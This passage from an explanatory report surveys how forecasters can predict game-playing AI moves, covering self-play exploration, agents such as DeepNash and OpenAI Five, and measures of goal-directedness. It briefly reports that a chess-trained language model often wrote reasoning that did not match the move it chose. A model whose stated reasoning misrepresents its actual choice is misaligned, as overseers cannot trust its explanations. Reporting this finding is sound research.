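Forgotten puzzles are also a poor sample of the network's play, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network failed to solve. In the broader set, T82 solves 88.6% of puzzles without search, so a forecaster who assumed it would play the winning move would usually be right. Even that set contains only positions with one clearly best move. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they checked, but they tested the causes only in T82. How often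 the last layers drop a winning move in normal games is unknown.

A forecaster who could inspect the network's activations would predict its moves better, though not perfectly. In the two filtered sets combined, the correct move is the top choice just before the last layer in about 21,900 puzzles, and the full network plays it in 83% of them.

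## New strategies from agents trained without search

Leela's networks learned from search results. An agent trained without search has to find new strategies by trial and error, or by generalising from what it learned that way.

### How a policy learns from its own moves

Most of these agents learn by policy gradient. The agent plays games against itself and picks each move at random, using the probabilities from its own policy. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to increase

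average of A(s, a) · log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to move a in position s. A(s, a) is the move's advantage, an estimate of how much better the game goes after this move than it usually does from the same position. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more probable and moves with a negative advantage less probable.

The average covers only the moves the agent played. Miłosz and colleagues point out that a move whose probability has reached zero never earns a reward again, so training can't raise its probability, even if the move would win.

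Suppose an agent returns to the same position many times. It plays a move with a probability of 5% about once in 20 visits, and a move with a probability of 0.01% about once in 10,000. A single try proves little, because each game returns only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If one of these moves wins 60% of games and the usual move wins 50%, their average results differ by 0.2, and it takes about 100 tries to distinguish this difference from chance. The agent needs about 2,000 visits to try the 5% move that often, and about a million for the 0.01% move.

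A rare move also gains probability slowly, because training reinforces it only when the agent plays it. In the simplest case, with two legal moves and no chance variation, the log odds of the better move grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability. By this formula, rising from 0.01% to 50% takes about 400 times as long as rising from 5% to 50%.

Search can test an unlikely move before committing to it, though it doesn't necessarily get to the move sooner than a policy-gradient agent would. Under AlphaGo's selection rule, a move with a prior of 0.01% might wait for 160,000 simulations, but these can all happen within one turn. If the move turns out badly, the program has lost one simulation and plays something else. A policy-gradient agent has to play the move in a game to learn anything about it, and can't take it back.

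Developers therefore often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more actions, so that the agent keeps trying unlikely ones. They can also change the starting positions, the opponents or the rewards, so that a useful action leads to a reward more often when the agent happens to try it.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five, one of the best-known agents of this kind, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. A copy of the same network controlled each hero on its team, choosing an action 7.5 times a second without tree search.

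OpenAI Five played like people in many ways, but it moved its heroes between areas of the map far more often. It sometimes attacked with a badly wounded hero, when human players would usually be cautious. It also used up supplies and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better moment. This description is based on players' comments rather than counts of actions. Berner and colleagues say that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and that their choice of rewards probably influenced it.

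The agent depended on human knowledge even though it did not train on human games. Programmers scripted how heroes bought items and learned abilities. During training, the program varied the items at random, partly by drawing on what people usually buy. The developers also used a shaped reward, which gives points for intermediate results as well as for winning. A win earned 5 points, destroying an outer tower earned 2.25, and losing a hero subtracted 1. Gaining small amounts of gold and experience also earned points.

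In a smaller experiment, the developers based the reward only on whether the agent won or lost. The agent learned much more slowly than it did with shaped rewards, but it still consistently beat a program with handwritten rules. It reached a rating of 155, compared with about 105 for that program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions.

The project ran into the limit of policy-gradient training with Roshan, a powerful monster on the Dota 2 map that neither team controls. Killing Roshan brings valuable rewards, but early in training the agents were too weak to do it. They learned to stay away, and still did so once they were strong enough to kill it. The developers solved this by setting Roshan's health to a random value between zero and full in each training game. Weak agents then sometimes killed it and could learn that attacking it was worthwhile.

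The developers had the same difficulty when they gave the agent control of a new action. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use the action, so it never found the few situations where it helped. They added an entropy bonus to counter this. They also played 20% of training games against older versions of the agent so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.

At about the same time, DeepMind developed AlphaStar, which reached a professional level in the strategy game StarCraft II. It is a weaker example of discovery without human help because statistics from human games guided decisions such as which buildings to construct first. If AlphaStar played an unusual opening, it would be hard to tell how much of the opening came from self-play.

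AlphaStar's main contribution to exploration was its choice of opponents. According to Berner and colleagues, DeepMind trained a league of agents, some of which learned to beat only certain others. This can preserve strategies that ordinary self-play would drop. A trick that beats one opponent and loses to everyone else does poorly on average, but an agent that trains only against that opponent will keep using it, so the opponent has to learn to counter it.

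### Hide-and-seek

The clearest record of new strategies appearing one after another comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the area. They received no reward for using the objects and had no human examples to learn from.

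The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers could not move. At first the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them. Later strategies appeared at roughly these points in training:

| Strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
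| Seekers ride a box to the shelter | 380 million |

To ride a box, a seeker pushes it next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. The simulation lets agents move themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker that grips the box under its feet takes the box with it. The seeker can then ride up to a shelter and look in. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

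These strategies are novel relative to the agents' own earlier play, since there are no human games to compare them with. Box riding also surprised the researchers, who had expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

Competition helped the agents explore because it changed which actions had a positive advantage. Moving a ramp gains a seeker little while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders build shelters, the same action can win the game, even though the objective is the same. If a seeker still moves ramps occasionally, training will start to reinforce it. Random layouts also helped, since when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less, the agents went through fewer stages and sometimes settled on simpler strategies.

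An experiment that produces no new strategies may have been stopped too early. Here, nothing new on this list appeared for about 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Someone who stopped training at 300 million games would have concluded that the agents would find no more strategies.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Hidden information makes self-play harder, because an agent that always plays the same way becomes predictable. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to choose tails, the first then switches to tails, and the two can keep switching indefinitely.

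Stratego poses this problem on a large scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity usually stays hidden until it fights. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash without using search or records of human games. The training was designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

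To stop the cycling, Perolat and colleagues changed the reward during training. When the agent makes a move, it receives

game reward − η · log(π / π_ref)

π is the probability its policy gave to the move, and π_ref is the probability the move had under a fixed reference policy. The opponent's moves add a matching term with the opposite sign. With η at 0.2, a move that the agent now plays 100 times less often than the reference policy earns a bonus of 0.2 × log(100), or about 0.92. That is almost as much as winning the game, which is worth 1. The bonus pushes back when a move is dying out, provided that the agent still plays it occasionally. Once training settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

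DeepNash also gives rare moves more credit than the basic method does. It divides a move's measured advantage by the probability of playing it, so a move with a probability of 0.01% can count 10,000 times as much when the agent plays it. This makes up for the rarity on average, but the estimates are noisy, and the agent still has to play the move for this to help.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and placed third in the all-time rankings. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a scout, one of its weakest pieces, as if the scout were its strongest. The opponent sent a spy to capture the supposed top piece and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash could have captured a fairly strong piece with its second-strongest piece but gave that move no probability, apparently because the capture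 would have revealed the identity of its own piece. Perolat and colleagues use words such as "bluffing" because a person would naturally describe the moves that way, but the words need not describe what the network computes.

DeepNash found these strategies on its own, but most were already familiar to people. Like strong human players, it seldom puts bombs in the front row, and it usually surrounds its flag with them. It occasionally leaves the flag unprotected, which experts including the former world champion Vincent de Boer think makes a player harder to predict. DeepNash is therefore good evidence that an agent can find sophisticated strategies without search or human examples, but weaker evidence that it can find ones humans have missed.

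A policy that explores by keeping a small probability on every move will occasionally play a terrible one, and a patient opponent can make waiting moves until that happens. DeepNash's developers therefore added a final stage of training that removes moves with a probability below 3%. During a game, DeepNash also filters out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a later Stratego program, Ataraxos, by self-play without search, then added search to choose its moves during games. A second network generates guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos simulates candidate moves against many of these guesses, estimates how good the results are, and updates its policy for the current decision only. The update works like one in training, except that it uses simulated moves instead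 of moves played in a game. A network still chooses the opening arrangement of the pieces without search.

Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. DeepNash had not reached that level. The match doesn't show how much search contributed, because Sokota and colleagues had also improved the training method.

Search is not always necessary for superhuman play in such games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players expand their territory, see only the area around it, and try to capture each other's base. The agent chose its moves without search and trained only against its current self, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32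 to 18.

Even this agent needed help to get started, because an untrained policy moves at random and almost never captures a distant base, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with the two bases only two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages as the agent improved. Their earlier agent, which learned from expert games and a shaped reward, had reached only the top 25 of the public rankings. The newer results show how strong the agent is but not whether its strategies are new, since an agent can beat the best humans by playing familiar strategies more accurately.

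### Retraining Leela's network without search

These agents started from scratch or nearly so. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues published an experiment that instead started from a strong chess player, the newer Leela network. They trained it further without search, using policy gradients for 2,000 steps while it played itself by choosing moves directly from its policy.

The researchers measured a move's advantage by comparing the network's evaluations before and after it, so the agent did not have to wait for the end of the game, and a single try can be very informative. They examined six positions in which training had corrected the network's choice. In five of them, the original network already rated the position after the winning move more highly than the one after its preferred move, so playing the winning move was enough to reveal the higher rating.

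The experiment compared several ways of keeping play varied. The first is an entropy bonus, which treats all legal moves alike. The other two are anchors, which penalise the policy for differing from the original network. A forward anchor uses the penalty

β · KL(original, new)

which is large when the new policy drops a move that the original network considered likely. If such a move falls from 30% to 0.3%, it adds 0.3 × log(100), or about 1.4, to the divergence. If a move that started at 0.01% becomes 100 times less likely, it adds only 0.0005. The forward anchor therefore protects moves the network already considered promising and does almost nothing for the rest. A reverse anchor swaps the two policies in the formula, which mainly discourages the new policy from playing moves the original one considered unlikely.

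The researchers ran each version in two ways. The program either sampled moves directly from the policy or favoured the most probable moves more strongly when the network was confident about the result of the game. The original network solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles.

| Method of keeping play varied | Puzzles solved, ordinary sampling | Elo change | Puzzles solved, adjusted sampling | Elo change |
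|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | −0.5 | 94.1% | +9.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 94.0% | +6.6 | 94.9% | −5.8 |
| Reverse anchor | 94.8% | +9.6 | 94.8% | +16.2 |
| Forward anchor | 94.7% | +16.6 | 94.9% | +11.7 |

The largest gain, 16.6 rating points, corresponds to an expected score of about 52% against the original network. Each rating change has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the best of eight results is likely to be partly luck. The version that solved puzzles most accurately did not become stronger.

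The positions where training changed the network's choice are more revealing. Across the 100,000 puzzles, the original network played a wrong move in 6,840 positions. Miłosz and colleagues sorted these by the probability the original network had given the correct move and counted how many the two anchored versions with adjusted sampling got right.

| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Corrected after training |
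|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Training corrected none of the 390 positions in the lowest group. At the next group's rate it would have corrected about 16, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. Neither version corrected a position where the right move had originally ranked sixth or lower. Most of the corrected moves had been close second choices, much like the overruled solutions in the older Leela network. Training raised the probability of a corrected move by around 40 percentage points on average.

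After the new training, the network chose better among moves it already considered plausible, but in these puzzles it found no winning move that it had nearly dismissed before. This fits the limit of policy-gradient training, but it doesn't prove that sampling is the cause, because moves with a low prior may also be harder to understand, and training anchored both versions in this comparison to the original network.

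Without any regulariser, the network's play collapsed onto one opening instead of becoming more exploratory. One sequence of the first two moves by each side had 99.9% of the probability, so self-play from the starting position would produce a different one only about once in 1,000 games. Covering 95% of play takes about 22,000 different sequences for the original network, 1,400 with the forward anchor and 700 with the reverse anchor. The collapse hardly affected the rating, so someone who measured only strength would have missed it.

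The version trained directly on puzzle solutions lost 258 Elo points. Its training positions were selected from people's games, whereas the self-play versions trained on positions that arose from their own moves. The comparison suggests that the modest gains from self-play depend on the source of the training positions as well as the quality of the chosen moves.

Two thousand steps are too few to show what long training would do. Each step used one move from each of 1,024 games, so the run covered about two million moves, whereas AlphaZero's chess training covered 44 million games. Suppose a kind of sacrifice is correct in one position out of 1,000, and the network gives it a probability of 1%. In two million moves, the network would play the sacrifice correctly about 20 times, compared with about 400 times if the probability were 20%.

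A run 100 times longer would raise the first figure to 2,000, which could well be enough to learn from if the probability stays at 1% while the network trains. If early training pushes it towards zero, more time doesn't help, and the forward anchor gives little protection to a move whose probability started so low. The long gap before box riding appeared in hide-and-seek is a reason to expect surprises from longer runs, but in that game the opponents kept changing and random layouts kept producing new situations.

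### Language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach chess to language models, which can write out their reasoning before naming a move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The model was too weak at chess to learn from rewards straight away, so they trained it on examples before using reinforcement learning. The Generals.io agent had a similar problem at the start, and its developers solved it by moving the bases closer together.

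Some examples gave a position and the best move. Others gave the best line of play, four to six moves long, counting both sides, followed by the expected change in the evaluation. A chess engine also scored the model's choices by ranking all legal moves and assigning them evenly spaced scores from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's moves and reduced its false statements about the board. On several chess tasks, the finished model did better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. But the model's performance before reinforcement learning partly predicted its performance afterward. Like the experiment with Leela's network, this suggests that reinforcement learning mostly builds on abilities a model already has.

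The study can't show whether a language model would discover new chess strategies by itself. The engine ranks the moves by searching, so the training still depends on search, and any unusual move that earns a high score is one the engine already ranks highly. The scoring also gives little extra credit for finding the best move. With 31 legal moves, the second-best scores 0.97, even if the best move wins and the second-best only draws. An agent rewarded only for the game's result gains much more from finding the win.

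After reinforcement learning, the models trained on the two kinds of examples played about equally well, but the one trained on single best moves often wrote reasoning that did not match the move it then chose. Predicting that model's moves from its explanations would therefore often fail. The model trained on whole lines wrote reasoning that was consistent with its choice, and its training was more stable.

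## Goal attribution as a method of predicting moves

A forecaster can predict a system's moves by attributing a goal to it, even if the system never states one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out this method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess computer as his main example. He describes three ways for an opponent to predict the computer's reply. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which is possible in principle but far too laborious in practice. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes the machine carries them out correctly. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes the machine has certain information and goals, and works out which move would best serve those goals.

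Dennett thought the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope was to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. Prediction from the design stance has since become easy again in one respect, because anyone can give a copy of Leela Chess Zero the same position and settings and see what it plays. Goal attribution is more useful to a forecaster who has no copy or wants to predict a system that hasn't been built yet.

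Dennett calls these predictions "very precarious" and gives several reasons. The forecaster may be wrong about the system's goals or the information it has. The goals may not single out one best move, as when AlphaZero's training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez that were about equally good. The forecaster may be too weak a player to find the move that best serves the goals. The system may have a flaw that makes it miss that move, as Leela's T82 network does when its last layers drop a winning sacrifice.

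The forecaster does the same calculation whether the computer really has beliefs and desires or only stores information.

### A goal that nobody programmed

Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no explicit rule to do this. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes this story and works out several ways a program could come to behave like this.

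The program might consider its pieces from weakest to strongest, moving on to a stronger piece only when it finds no good enough move with a weaker one. If the programmer designed the scoring for the middle game, when there are more chances to attack, few opening moves would score well and the program would reach the queen too soon. Alternatively, it might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents would exploit until only the queen could protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in that case, bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal.

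Cummins also considers a program with a direct instruction to bring out the queen early. He argues that even this program would not believe that it should do so, because executing a rule is different from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it has no belief about stretching.

Against good opponents in ordinary games, the programmer's remark would predict the moves of all these programs equally well. But against a weak opponent who never threatened the knights, the program with poor tactics could leave its queen on its starting square, while the one with the direct instruction would still bring it out. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar games may therefore fail to predict it in unfamiliar ones.

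Nobody could have worked out the queen rule from the program's objective, since bringing the queen out early makes winning harder. An observer learns the rule by watching games. The rule summarises past behaviour but is phrased as a goal, so a forecaster who uses it is predicting by data similarity.

### The result, the next move and the effect of a change

Knowing a player's goal often helps much more in predicting the result of a game than in predicting the moves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose a weak chess player watches the former world champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. To predict either player's move, the spectator can only look for the best one, and would make the same guess for both players in the same position. The spectator's belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only their forecast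 of who will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can confidently predict that they will get there.

This kind of forecast requires assumptions about what the player wants and how capable the player is. A higher Elo rating points to a win only if both players are trying to win. If the stronger player were trying to lose, greater skill would make a loss more likely. But the forecaster does not need to know which moves will lead to the result. For example, someone could have expected AlphaGo to win its second game against Lee Sedol while thinking there was almost no chance it would play move 37.

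A forecaster may also want to know how play would change if the objective or the rules changed. In Saavedra's position, White promotes to a rook because a queen only draws. The queen would be just as good if a draw counted as much as a win, or if the rules gave the win to the player who delivers stalemate. A forecaster who attributes a goal to the player can work out both answers without seeing any games under the new conditions, whereas one who relies on old games has no reason to change the forecast.

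The program's play may not change, since a policy-only agent, like the network tested on Horde, needs retraining before it can take account of a new rule.

### Formal measures

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent hypothesis specifies what the system optimises and derives the outputs from that. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on how well each kind of hypothesis predicted its behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with objects moving around a small grid.

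The same arithmetic applies to the three pawn promotions used earlier to compare forecasters. Goal attribution had a total log score of −1.42 on those moves, and the human record had −4.57. If the odds start even, the three moves raise them to about 23 to 1 in favour of the goal hypothesis, though a few more ordinary promotions would reverse the result.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a new rule made any promotion to a rook an immediate loss. A program that searches under the new rule would stop promoting to a rook in Saavedra's position. A network with fixed settings would keep doing so, but the same network together with its training process would learn to stop. Whether the network counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the observer includes training as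 part of the system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. Their goal hypothesis gives more probability to options that serve the goal better, and a setting controls how strongly it favours them. The measure uses the setting that fits the behaviour best. For a single choice among k options, it is

average log probability of the options chosen − log(1/k)

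This measure is the goal-attribution forecaster's log score minus the score for spreading probability evenly over the k options. A system that chooses at random gets zero, and one that always takes the single best option gets the maximum, log k.

In a position with 30 legal moves and only one winning move, a player who always finds it scores log 30, or 3.40. If 15 of the 30 moves win, a perfect player can score at most log 2, or 0.69, because the goal does not distinguish between the 15. A player who pursues the goal well can therefore still score low when many moves achieve it.

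A high score doesn't show that a forecaster needs the goal, either. The measure compares goal attribution with random guessing, so a program that looked up winning moves in a table would score as high as one that searched for them. A forecaster could predict the table program's moves just as well from its past games. To find out whether the goal adds information, a forecaster has to compare the forecast that uses it with the best one that doesn't.

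### The critique of these measures

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. Its main example, taken from MacDermott and colleagues, is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze.

If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for it as any other. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and its path may fit all three goals. A second mouse makes prediction harder, because the best move for each may depend on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

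MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, which applies to the maze without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum score in that maze, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But zero is the right score for forecasting, because knowing the goal does not help predict where the mouse will go.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goals from ability. They first measure what a system can do and then work out the best behaviour for a system with those abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could in theory solve several of their problem cases, and that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions.

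Board games avoid some of these difficulties because developers write down the objective, but the problem of how precisely to describe the goal remains. A program that plays to win and one that plays to win quickly will make the same move in many positions, so an observer can distinguish them only in positions where the two goals lead to different moves.

The critique weakens claims about what a system really wants more than it weakens forecasting. An observer chooses which goal to assume, but the system's moves determine how well the resulting forecast scores. Two observers who assume different goals can compare their log scores on the same moves.

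Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about chess networks, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. The probe that found later moves in T82 used the network's activations in a given position instead of its parameters, but it identified a move, not a goal.

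### How large a value gap outweighs the prior

A forecaster can use both the record and the goal by multiplying a prior by a term that grows with a move's value:

probability of a move ∝ prior × exp(value / λ)

The prior can come from human games, the program's own games or its network. This formula comes from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. As before, λ weights the penalty for differing from the prior, so a small λ makes value matter more.

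For two moves A and B, the formula gives

P(B) / P(A) = (prior of B / prior of A) × exp((value of B − value of A) / λ)

If the values are equal, the last factor is 1 and the goal has no effect on the choice between the two moves. If the prior favours A, the forecast ranks B above A only when

value of B − value of A > λ × log(prior of A / prior of B)

Suppose A has a prior of 0.3, B has a prior of 0.0001 and λ is 0.01. The prior ratio is 3,000 and its logarithm is about 8, so B needs an advantage of about 0.08. On the scale from −1 to 1, that is four percentage points in the chance of winning if there are no draws. The gaps for other priors and other values of λ, with A's prior still at 30%, are:

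| Prior of B | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 2.40 |

Two values can differ by at most 2, so the last gap is impossible. With λ at 0.3, the forecaster would never predict a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 over one with a prior of 30%, however much higher its value.

The choice of prior matters as much as the values. With λ at 0.01, move 37 would need a value 0.08 higher than such a rival's if its prior were Google's 1 in 10,000, but only 0.002 higher if its prior were KataGo's 25%.

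A gap below the threshold can still improve a forecast. In the worked example, an advantage of 0.04 leaves A as the first choice but shortens the odds against B from 3,000:1 to 55:1. If the program plays B, the forecaster's log score for that move is better by about 4.

The formula is only a model, and AlphaZero's search approximates a different one:

probability of a move = λ × prior / (α − value)

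Here α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* describes the two as slightly different, but the difference is large for very unlikely moves. With the same priors and λ, and all other moves clearly worse, B overtakes A in AlphaZero's version at an advantage of only 0.006.

This is because the exponential version penalises giving a lot of probability to moves that the prior nearly ruled out, whereas AlphaZero's version mainly penalises giving very little probability to moves that the prior favoured. AlphaZero's low threshold applies only once the search has estimated B's value, and the search may take a long time to try a move with such a low prior. For priors of 30% and 20%, the thresholds are closer, at 0.004 and 0.002.

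A forecaster also has to estimate the values, and small errors can greatly change the prediction when λ is small. With λ at 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the gap between two moves' values changes the odds by a factor of almost 150. A forecaster with less accurate values should therefore use a larger λ and rely more on the record. The forecaster also needs to estimate the values the program will compute, even if they are wrong. After Lee Sedol's wedge in the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged the position, so the best reply was a poor guide to the one it chose.

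### Adding search to a model of human players

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding value estimates to a forecast based on past games improves predictions of human players' moves. For chess, they used three Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million Lichess games to imitate players in one rating range. For Go, they trained a network on professional games. They then ran a tree search of 50 simulations per move, using the network's policy as the prior and its value output, also learned from human games, as the estimate of who would win.

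The exploration constant c sets how closely the search follows the prior. The table gives the percentage of human moves that the forecast ranked first, with a standard error of about 0.1.

| Players | Network alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
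| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improved the forecasts by up to 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go. The gain for the weakest players is barely larger than the error. In every row, a search that gave the prior too little weight predicted worse than no search at all. This probably explains why earlier researchers, who used a chess engine's normal settings, found that search harms predictions of human moves.

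With so few simulations, λ is about c/7, so the best tested settings correspond to a λ of about 0.7 for the two weaker groups and 0.3 for the two stronger ones. Jacob and colleagues think stronger players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. They also found that search improves a network's predictions most when the players are rated above those it learned from. Knowing the goal can therefore partly make up for learning from weaker players' games.

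The strongest settings were not the best for prediction. With c at 0.5, the search scored 94% against the 1900 network alone but predicted players in that range less accurately than the network did. With c at 2, it scored 88% and predicted them better. A program trained without human games is much worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, from upper-amateur to superhuman strength, and found that they matched only 35% to 43% of professionals' moves.

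For players rated 1900 to 1999, the gain from search was 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 with ten minutes, and 2.2 with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. For players rated 1500 to 1599, it rose from 0.2 points at three minutes to 0.7 at ten. The figures for the slowest games are uncertain by about half a point, but the pattern is consistent with people calculating more when they have more time.

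The log score improved too, from −1.440 to −1.418 for players rated 1900 to 1999. On average, the forecast gave about 2% more probability to the move played, for example 51% instead of 50%. Jacob and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the search's values with AlphaZero's formula. They could not use visit counts, because a search of 50 simulations does not always try the move that the human plays, and a single such case makes the score minus infinity.

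Search did not clearly improve predictions of human orders in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. Jacob and colleagues used a method that approaches the exponential formula and looked one turn ahead. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as many points in play. Without the prior, its predictions were much worse. A likely reason search did not clearly help is that the value of an order depends on what six other people do, which makes the forecaster's values less reliable than in chess or Go.

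### Stronger players and stronger engines

*Matilda* extends the test to much higher ratings. In this system, Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish scores each of them, and a small network learns how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In Lichess blitz games by players rated above 3000, the adjustment raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%.

In the raw data for players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from declared bots or accounts that Lichess had flagged, mostly for cheating. The study removed these accounts; otherwise, Stockfish would mostly have been predicting other engines' moves.

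The improvement from 60.1% to 66.1% doesn't come from search alone, because the small network also learned from additional games by strong players. To isolate the effect of search, the study trained pairs of models with the same design on the same, smaller set of moves, giving the engine's scores to only one model in each pair. The results can be put on the same scale as those of Jacob and colleagues by expressing both as a percentage reduction in log loss, which is the log score without its minus sign.

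| Players | Source of the values | Reduction in log loss from search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1500–1599 | Human-trained network | 0.7% |
| Chess, 1900–1999 | Human-trained network | 1.5% |
| Chess, 2800–2900 | Stockfish | 2.3% |
| Chess, 2900–3000 | Stockfish | 5.1% |
| Chess, above 3000 | Stockfish | 9.6% |
| Go, strong amateurs | KataGo | About 0 |
| Go, professionals, 2014–15 | KataGo | 1.8% |
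| Go, professionals, 2015–16 | Human-trained network | 2.1% |
| Go, professionals, 2025 | KataGo | 2.2% |

The rows with a human-trained network come from Jacob and colleagues. The studies use different searches and starting networks, so they are only roughly comparable. Both found larger gains for stronger chess players, and their results for Go professionals are close. The professionals of 2014 and 2015 played before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so the gain for them can't come from their copying the moves of superhuman programs.

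The full system's gain over Maia-3 is under 1% in each rating range from 2500 to 2800, then 4% from 2800 to 2900. This jump may arise because Stockfish scored blitz positions only for players above 2800, so the system had no search results to use for most positions below that rating. The study interprets the jump as a sign that calculation sets the very best players apart.

Rapid games, which are slower than blitz, give a fairer view because Stockfish scored rapid games at ratings of 2500 and above. Between 2700 and 2800, the gain was 6.8% in rapid games and 0.4% in blitz. Part of this difference arises because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games and so predicts rapid ones less well. Even so, the rapid results and the gains that Jacob and colleagues found at 1900 indicate that the jump at 2800 reflects where Stockfish supplied scores more than it reflects the players.

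The evidence on thinking time is also less clear than in the earlier experiment. The full system improved on Maia-3 by 4.1% for moves made with under 10 seconds left on the clock and by 2.6% for moves made with over a minute left. Both figures combine players of different ratings, as well as positions with and without engine scores, so they don't show that people calculate more when short of time.

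The value-gap rule implies that engine scores should help most when the move the record favours is much worse than another. *Matilda* identifies positions where Stockfish rates Maia-3's first choice at least one pawn worse than the best move. Players rated above 3000 avoided that choice 83% of the time, compared with a baseline of 35%. Such positions made up about 5% of the test set for players rated above 2800 but accounted for about a third of the net gain from search.

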